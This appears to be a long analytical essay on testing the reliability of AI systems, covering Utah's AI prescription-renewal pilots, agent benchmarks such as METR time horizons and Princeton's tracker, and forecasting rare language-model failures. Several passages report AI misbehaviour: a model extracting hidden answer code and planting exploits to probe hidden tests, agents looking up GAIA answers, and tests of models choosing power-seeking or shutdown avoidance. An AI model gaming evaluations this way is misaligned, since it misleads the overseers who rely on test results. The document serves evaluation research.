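The manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics have deployed IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. There is good evidence that devices of this type get more people screened. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises a randomised trial in which an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

Accuracy in routine use is harder to measure. A patient whom the device clears usually has no second exam, so nobody learns of a miss until later, if at all. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes a similar point, that removing the clinician also removes a continual source of feedback. Researchers need a separate reading of each patient's images to measure sensitivity. They had these readings for 30,405 consecutive screenings in England, in which EyeArt, a competing device, detected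 95.7% of the cases needing referral. That result is encouraging for the technology, but it can't be applied to IDx-DR, which uses different software.

When the manufacturer paired an improved system with a cheaper handheld camera, it used a new study rather than relying on the 2018 results. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes this study, which took place at eight primary care sites in 2023. The FDA advised on the endpoints and statistics. The researchers publicly registered the endpoints and analysis on 29 March, 26 days after enrolment began and eight months before it ended.

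### Utah's first 250 patients

Doctronic, a New York company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It can't start a treatment or change a dose. Utah law reserves renewal decisions for licensed professionals, but the state has agreed not to enforce the relevant rules against the company during the pilot.

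The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, requires physicians to review prescription renewals before they reach a pharmacy for the first 250 patients overall, and after they reach it for the next 1,000. Physicians then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported a much stricter rule, under which physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The contract lists nine classes, so the reported rule would have required 2,250 reviews before the first stage ended for all of them.

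If the system handles 250 patients without an error, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 1.2% on its error rate at 95% confidence. At that bound, a system processing 100,000 renewals a year could still make up to 1,200 errors. Another 1,000 patients without an error would lower the bound to 0.24%.

Neither stage is likely to reveal a rare, severe error. If the system makes one such error in every 10,000 renewals, the chance of seeing it is 2.5% in the first 250 patients and 12% in all 1,250. The error rate for any one class of medicine could also be well above the overall bound. Five of the 192 medicines on the list prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding. If patients requested all medicines equally often, six or seven of the first 250 would request one of these five. Even if the system made no errors for seven patients, the upper bound on its error rate for these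 medicines would be 35%.

Utah has since approved other pilots with the same structure. Legion's system renews only psychiatric medicines. Unlike the other two, Nolla Health's system can write first-time prescriptions for acne, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that it may choose from only eight topical medicines.

| Pilot | Reviewed before issue | Reviewed afterwards | 95% bound if the first stage has no errors |
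|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | first 250 patients | next 1,000 patients, then 5% to 10% monthly | 1.2% |
| Legion | first 250 requests | next 1,000 requests, then monthly samples | 1.2% |
| Nolla | first 100 patients | next 400 patients, then at least 10% monthly | 3.0% |

Nolla's shorter first stage is reasonable if the worst likely outcome is irritated skin, as its chief executive argues.

### After an error

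During the first stage, a physician who disagrees with a renewal can stop it before it reaches the pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that each disagreement then gets a risk score based on an established academic procedure, and that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second stage. The company also has to report complaints and any harm it learns of, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

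But the contract sets no passing score for the measures it lists, such as the rate of agreement between physicians and the AI. An error doesn't restart the count, and the contract doesn't require a longer test after one, whereas Littlewood and Wright's method would. The officials therefore decide whether the system has passed.

For Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce did set numbers, requiring over 98% agreement in the first stage and over 99% in the second. The first stage allows four disagreements in 250 requests, which leaves an upper bound of 3.6% on the disagreement rate. The second allows nine in the next 1,000, which leaves an upper bound of 1.6%. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2%, which doesn't meet the first stage's requirement, still has a 44% chance of passing that stage. These gates are loose, but the company at least knows what it has to achieve.

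Doctronic's results for the first five months would not meet Legion's standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. When the AI instead referred a case to a physician, the physician considered the referral justified 69% of the time and overly cautious the rest.

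The 97% figure is inflated because second physicians reviewed only the disputed renewals, so their opinions could turn a disagreement into an approval but never the reverse. Had they also checked the renewals that the first physician approved, they would probably have objected to some. All of the reviewers relied on information that the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might miss it too. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

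However, a request for a laboratory result doesn't prove that the renewal was dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the state's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the company had rated no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate risk". Second physicians sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases, so requiring complete agreement is unrealistic. In a better test, two physicians would judge every case separately, without seeing the AI's recommendation. The test would then compare how often they disagree with the AI and with each other.

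The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October, physicians were still approving every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

### The remaining safeguards

Once physicians stop reviewing prescription renewals in advance, patients depend on the list of permitted medicines, the AI's own referrals, the pharmacist and the later audit.

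The list excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics, which prevents some of the most dangerous mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's proposals to require a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, and current laboratory values for three drugs that prevent clots. The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, which had been on the list from the start. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs.

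The AI can refer a case only if it has some sign of a problem. The dispensing database lists the medicines a patient received, but it does not reliably include laboratory results, diagnoses or drug reactions. The memorandum acknowledges that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It still recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records rather than require it, because a requirement would exclude people who have no regular doctor.

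Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can ask a physician to look at it. How often they do so is tracked under the contract, but that rate doesn't show how many bad renewals they let through. Investigators could measure this directly by having actors submit requests with hidden reasons for refusal. An outside team has tested the system with hostile requests and found potential weaknesses, though the state considers harm to ordinary users unlikely.

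The monthly audit comes too late for the patients whose renewals were wrong, but it can stop an error from recurring. If physicians sample 10% of renewals, the system would have to process about 300,000 before the physicians had a 95% chance of seeing an error that happens once in 10,000 renewals.

### Access, human error and medical objections

The case for accepting these bars is similar to the case for IDx-DR. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and research that associates missed medication with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30% of that problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, but his figure includes people who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals wouldn't help most of them. The state doesn't yet have robust evidence of the pilot's benefits because it plans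 to measure most of them later.

Physicians aren't a perfect standard either. According to the memorandum, covering clinicians often approve renewals in batches with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists are already allowed to give a 30-day emergency refill from their own records. This is a good reason not to demand perfection from an AI. But the memorandum also reports that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. Without a measured human error rate, nobody can set a gate relative to human performance, like the one for driverless cars, and the claim that the AI is at least as safe remains a guess.

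In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme, which they had learned of only after it began. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes their argument that a renewal requires a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash, for example, the clinician has to work out whether the medicine is the cause. The state refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That reason applies only to the first stage, and the board was mainly worried about what would happen without physician review.

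Another objection is that the system may change after it has been reviewed. Physicians judged some of the AI's referrals overly cautious, and Doctronic's other co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more renewals. This might improve access, but the contract doesn't require the company to repeat the earlier reviews on the new version. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor whose commentary TechTarget summarises, warns that vendors may make significant changes after approval with less scrutiny than at the start. The makers of IDx-DR ran a new study when they changed their camera and software, and a rule requiring similar retesting would suit Utah.

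Mello also finds the contract unclear about who is responsible if a renewal injures a patient. The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for its device. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026 the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

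## AI agents and repeated success

Unlike the retinal device and the prescription system, which each do one narrow job, AI agents do many kinds of work. Developers usually describe an agent's ability by the share of a benchmark's tasks it completes, often with a single attempt at each. But one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. A single successful run shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 5%, because an agent with a lower rate would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding on that run.

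### At least once and every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs, with independent runs and k = 8:

pass@8 = 1 − 0.1^8 = 99.999999%

pass^8 = 0.9^8 = 43%

The right measure depends on whether someone can pick out a successful run. A mathematician with an automatic proof checker can make eight attempts and keep one that passes, so pass@8 is the right measure. A shop whose agent handles eight refund requests needs all eight to be right. To have a 90% chance of getting all eight right, the agent must succeed in 98.7% of runs.

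The 43% figure assumes that the agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. If it instead always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its single-run success rate and its pass^k are both 90%, however large k is. An agent that scores 90% on a benchmark can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%, and testers must repeat the runs to find out where in that range it falls.

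Pan and colleagues recommend that developers report all-of-k results, and OpenAI has done so for at least one test. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its new model GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts. The test requires models to find and use figures in real spreadsheets and reports. This result alone is compatible with a single-attempt accuracy anywhere from 62.5% to 91%.

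### The Princeton measurements

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA's 165 tasks for a general assistant involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent acts as a customer service worker who talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

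Each agent attempted every task five times. If a model had a randomness setting, the team set it to zero, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. The team also reworded each task's instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the tools' data. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and a language model checked their work for broken rules. These tests produced twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

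| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How similar the types of action are from run to run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequence is from run to run |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and tool use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, divided by ordinary accuracy |
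| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often the agent was more confident in a success than in a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
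| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | One minus the average severity of the violations |

Outcome consistency on a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The overall figure is the average across tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2, because some tasks would have the same result in all five runs by luck. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, and the team corrected the mistake after readers pointed it out.

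Since outcome consistency ignores accuracy, an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. A gate that required only a minimum consistency score could let such an agent through.

Outcome consistency is more informative when combined with accuracy. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 80% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.85, so the average of p̂(1 − p̂) across its tasks is (1 − 0.85)/4, or 0.0375. Multiplying by 5/4, to correct for having only five runs, gives a 4.7% chance that one run succeeds and the next run of the same task fails. Dividing by the 80% chance that the first run succeeds gives about a 6% chance that the agent, having succeeded at a task once, fails on its next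 attempt. For the least consistent agent, the same calculation gives more than 25%.

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating between the tasks it will complete and those it will fail. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which tasks to check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so Rabanser and colleagues use it alone as the predictability score.

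The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with low, medium and high severity counting as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. If an agent scores 0.80 on those three dimensions and commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks, its safety score is 0.99, and including it would raise the overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any decline in safety as violating a hard constraint. In the tracker, the agent with the second-highest overall reliability still broke a rule in about 6% of tasks.

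The separate safety score has a similar weakness. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with severe violations in 1%. A gate should set a separate limit for each severity class, as aviation does.

### Uneven gains in reliability

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured customer service tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail.

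The gains also differed between dimensions. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make some fail.

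Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the scoring. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and has little room to rise, since all 15 agents already score at least 0.84 on it. Outcome consistency also falls when an agent goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time, so a real improvement can look like a loss of reliability. But this doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both more accurate than their predecessors, were no more reliable on GAIA. At high accuracy, further gains should usually make outcomes more consistent.

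The study is too small to support a gate against rare failures. Even if an agent broke no rules in any of the 130 runs of the 26 clean τ-bench tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate would be 2.3%, assuming repeated runs of the same task are independent. Rabanser and colleagues didn't test deliberate attacks. They used one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another might have given different results. The language model that judged safety can also make mistakes.

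Some GAIA successes weren't genuine either. When the team audited its scaffold, it found that agents could get the correct answers through a file on the test machine, and that many had looked them up on websites that copied the benchmark. The team blocked both routes before publishing the final results.

In late November 2026, Princeton University's tracker still covered the same 15 agents, the newest of which ran on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It therefore can't show whether later models such as GPT-6 Astra are more consistent. Other evidence suggests that these later models still fall short in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

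### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, where a task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. The 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds in 80% of attempts, is always shorter. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so neither horizon measures how long an agent spends working.

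METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve of success rate against the logarithm of task length, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

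An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) would be about 33% across the whole group. An agent with an even chance on every task would have a pass^8 of 0.4%. Much of GPT-5's failure rate therefore came from tasks it always failed, which users could learn to avoid.

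### Ord's constant-hazard model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple model of how success falls with task length. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, however far it has got. If its 50% horizon is T, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T). An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. The model applies pass^k to the parts of a task, because the agent has to complete every part.

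The horizon for any other success rate p is then T × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord found that this model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. He took the fit as a sign that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. People completed about half of 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, or the result may come from pooling people of different ability.

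The model predicts Claude Opus 4.5's performance poorly. On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, which AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, rounds to 4 hours 50 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. For 27-minute tasks, the model predicts a failure rate of 6% instead of 20%.

The table compares Opus 4.5 with two earlier models. The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The "declining hazard" column is calculated from Ord's later revision of the model.

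| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant hazard | 80% horizon, declining hazard | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 27 minutes |

Ord revised his constant-hazard model in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that the hazard falls during a task. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/T)^k), where k = 1 gives the original model and a smaller k means that failures come disproportionately early. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, agents do better on long tasks than Ord first thought and worse on short ones.

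The revised model comes closer for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 but is further off for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A k of about 0.48 would fit both Opus figures, but Hamilton's estimate for Opus was close to the estimates for other agents. Ord found this puzzling and thought it might be noise, since there is little data on any single model.

The hazard can fall even if an agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents fail the hard ones early, and the runs still going are mostly on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in his first paper, and it is consistent with GPT-5 always completing some tasks and never completing others. A company therefore shouldn't relax its supervision just because an agent has worked for an hour without trouble.

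Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold while the 80% horizon less than doubled. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates across its series of models, so this pair of models may be unusual. But it shows that a company can't use a particular agent's 50% horizon to infer how reliable that agent is on short tasks.

### Why a 99% horizon is hard to measure

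METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If 2% of short tasks had wrong answer keys, even a perfect agent would score only 98% and would have no 99% horizon. This is a realistic worry, since nearly half the original τ-bench airline tasks had errors.

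A 99% horizon can't be reliably calculated from the 50% horizon, because the result depends on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a declining hazard with k = 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. Ord reports that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. He slightly prefers Hamilton's but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". For a particular job, testers can measure the success rate directly by running short tasks of that kind. About 300 without a failure would show at least 99% success with 95% confidence, though estimating one-in-a-million failures takes different methods.

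### The latest horizons and their limits

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, though the models hadn't changed. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks aren't long enough.

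The results increasingly depend on how METR treats cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these runs. A reliability gate should count runs that involve cheating as failures, even if the final answer is right.

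METR released another update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

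Time horizons seem to be much shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded by themselves on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. An average across these types would be a poor basis for deciding which work an agent may do alone.

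These figures provide another rough check on Ord's models. If the hazard is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 46% on the shorter tasks should become about 21% on the longer ones. OpenAI reported 35%, which suggests a declining hazard, although the two groups may contain different kinds of work.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. METR's explanation of its method supports part of this criticism. METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR's figures can still be right for the tasks it tests, but they aren't evidence that an agent can do a particular company's work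 unsupervised.

### From supervised to unsupervised work

Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to production, with higher minimums for more autonomous agents. They suggest, for example, that a customer service agent should meet thresholds for consistency and predictability, and that a coding agent might face stricter rules on destructive operations.

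The right numbers depend on the job. Suppose a shop receives 200 refund requests a day. An agent proposes a decision on each, and an employee approves or corrects it. The shop now wants the agent to issue refunds of up to $100 by itself. It could set a gate like this one before looking at any results:

| Requirement | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated success | 500 past requests, eight runs each, some with the customer's message reworded | All eight runs correct on at least 462 requests |
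| No forbidden refunds | The agent's proposals on live requests, before any correction | None in 2,995 requests |
| Useful work | The same live requests | The agent passes no more than 30% of them to staff |
| Limited permissions | Attempts to exceed $100 or open another customer's account | The payment system blocks every attempt |

Passing the first test shows, with 95% confidence, that the agent would get all eight runs right on more than 90% of requests. The sample size is 500 requests rather than 4,000 runs because repeated runs of the same request aren't independent. The eight runs include rewordings because the Princeton agents differed most in robustness when requests were reworded. In this test, handing a request to staff counts as correct if the agent lacked the information to decide.

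The second test takes 15 days and supports a limit of one forbidden refund in 1,000 requests. At that limit, the agent would issue about 73 forbidden refunds a year, costing the shop at most $7,300. If the shop raised the refund cap to $1,000, it would need a limit of one in 10,000 and a 150-day test to keep the same maximum loss.

The supervised period provides realistic requests at little risk, but the reliability of its record depends on the employee's judgement. An employee who sees the agent's proposal before judging the request may approve a mistake, so a second employee should judge a random sample of the requests without seeing the agent's proposals. The permissions need a separate test because the $100 cap limits the loss only if the agent can't get around it. Pan and colleagues also recommend a written procedure that lists the agent's permitted tools, its prohibited actions and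 the conditions under which it must stop or ask for help.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve their reliability scores without fixing the faults, and that organisations might treat a good score as enough reason to deploy. The shop can reduce the first risk by drawing new requests for each test and keeping them from the agent's developer. To reduce the second, it needs a rule for taking away the agent's new authority.

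Suppose that once the agent starts working alone, staff review ten random decisions a day, and the shop restores supervision if they find two forbidden refunds within a 30-day month. An agent exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would trigger this rule in about 4% of months. If an update raised the rate to 1 in 100, the rule would trigger in about 80% of months. In the first month at that higher rate, the agent would issue about 60 forbidden refunds, costing up to $6,000.

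## Language models and failures too rare to appear in tests

The shop can check its limit by counting mistakes, because a mistake that happens once in 1,000 requests will probably turn up within a few weeks of supervised work. Counting is much less useful for a language model that answers a billion queries a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, the model would fail 1,000 times a day, yet a developer who tried 1,000 queries before release would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of failures that don't appear in tests.

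A failure can be rare because hardly anyone sends the query that causes it, or because the model, which chooses its words partly at random, gives a harmful reply to that query only once in many thousands of attempts. Extreme-value forecasting mainly addresses rare queries, and importance sampling addresses rare replies.

### Elicitation probability

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, starts by giving each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test collects one reply per query, so it can't distinguish a query that the model always refuses from one that it refuses 9,999 times in 10,000. Their elicitation probabilities differ, which is informative even if every reply in the test was safe.

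Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability in three ways. The first, which takes the least compute, is to calculate the chance that the model writes a specific harmful sentence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the answer without any sampling. But this leaves out every other way of conveying the same information. The second is to supply the start of the sentence and read off the probability of one key word, which assumes that an attacker can put words into the model's reply. The third is to sample many replies and count how many contain the key word. This is closest to what a developer wants to know, but it takes a lot of compute, and 100 replies to a query will usually contain no example of an output with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

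Three forecasts follow from these probabilities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of the n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

### Extending the tail

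A developer who has tested 1,000 queries has no direct evidence about the worst query in 100,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, offers a way to extrapolate. Its central result is that the largest values in samples from a wide range of distributions settle into one of three patterns as the samples grow. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel and proceed as follows:

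1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out the share S of test queries that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the next, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through these ten points. The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores.
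4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

This invented example uses 1,000 test queries. The ten highest scores cover the top 1% to the top 0.1% of queries, and the lower two rows extend the line beyond those scores.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
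| 1 in 100 (tested) | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.53 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.83 | 1 in 10 |

The score rises by 0.69 each time the number of queries grows tenfold, but the probability rises much faster. No test query has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, so the developer would almost certainly see 1,000 safe replies. Yet the forecast gives the worst of 100,000 queries a one in ten chance of producing it. The aggregate risk is higher still, at about 36%, because many slightly less dangerous queries add to it.

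Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation probabilities follow the Gumbel pattern, which extreme value theory doesn't guarantee. They support the assumption with a loose analogy to how a model's prediction error falls with more training, and then test whether the forecasts come true.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test for misuse, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to draw out harmful information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. To test for misaligned behaviour, they generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model's role and manner. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

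In each case they made a forecast from a small sample and compared it with the result for a much larger one. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast | Test queries | Queries forecast | Error, extreme-value method | Error, simpler method |
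|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst query | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 50 | 250 |
| Misuse, share of queries over a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | up to 100,000 | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 20 | 330 |
| Misaligned choice, worst system prompt | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choice, share of prompts over 50% | 100 to 1,000 | up to 100,000 | 11 | 12,500 |

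An average error of a factor of 50 would be far too large for a gate with a numerical limit. But the errors varied widely. About 72% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an enormous relative error did not matter in practice. When forecasting for 90,000 queries from 900 test queries, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

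Underestimates of risk matter most for a gate. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk for misuse 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer who treated the extreme-value forecast as an upper limit would still be wrong about a third of the time.

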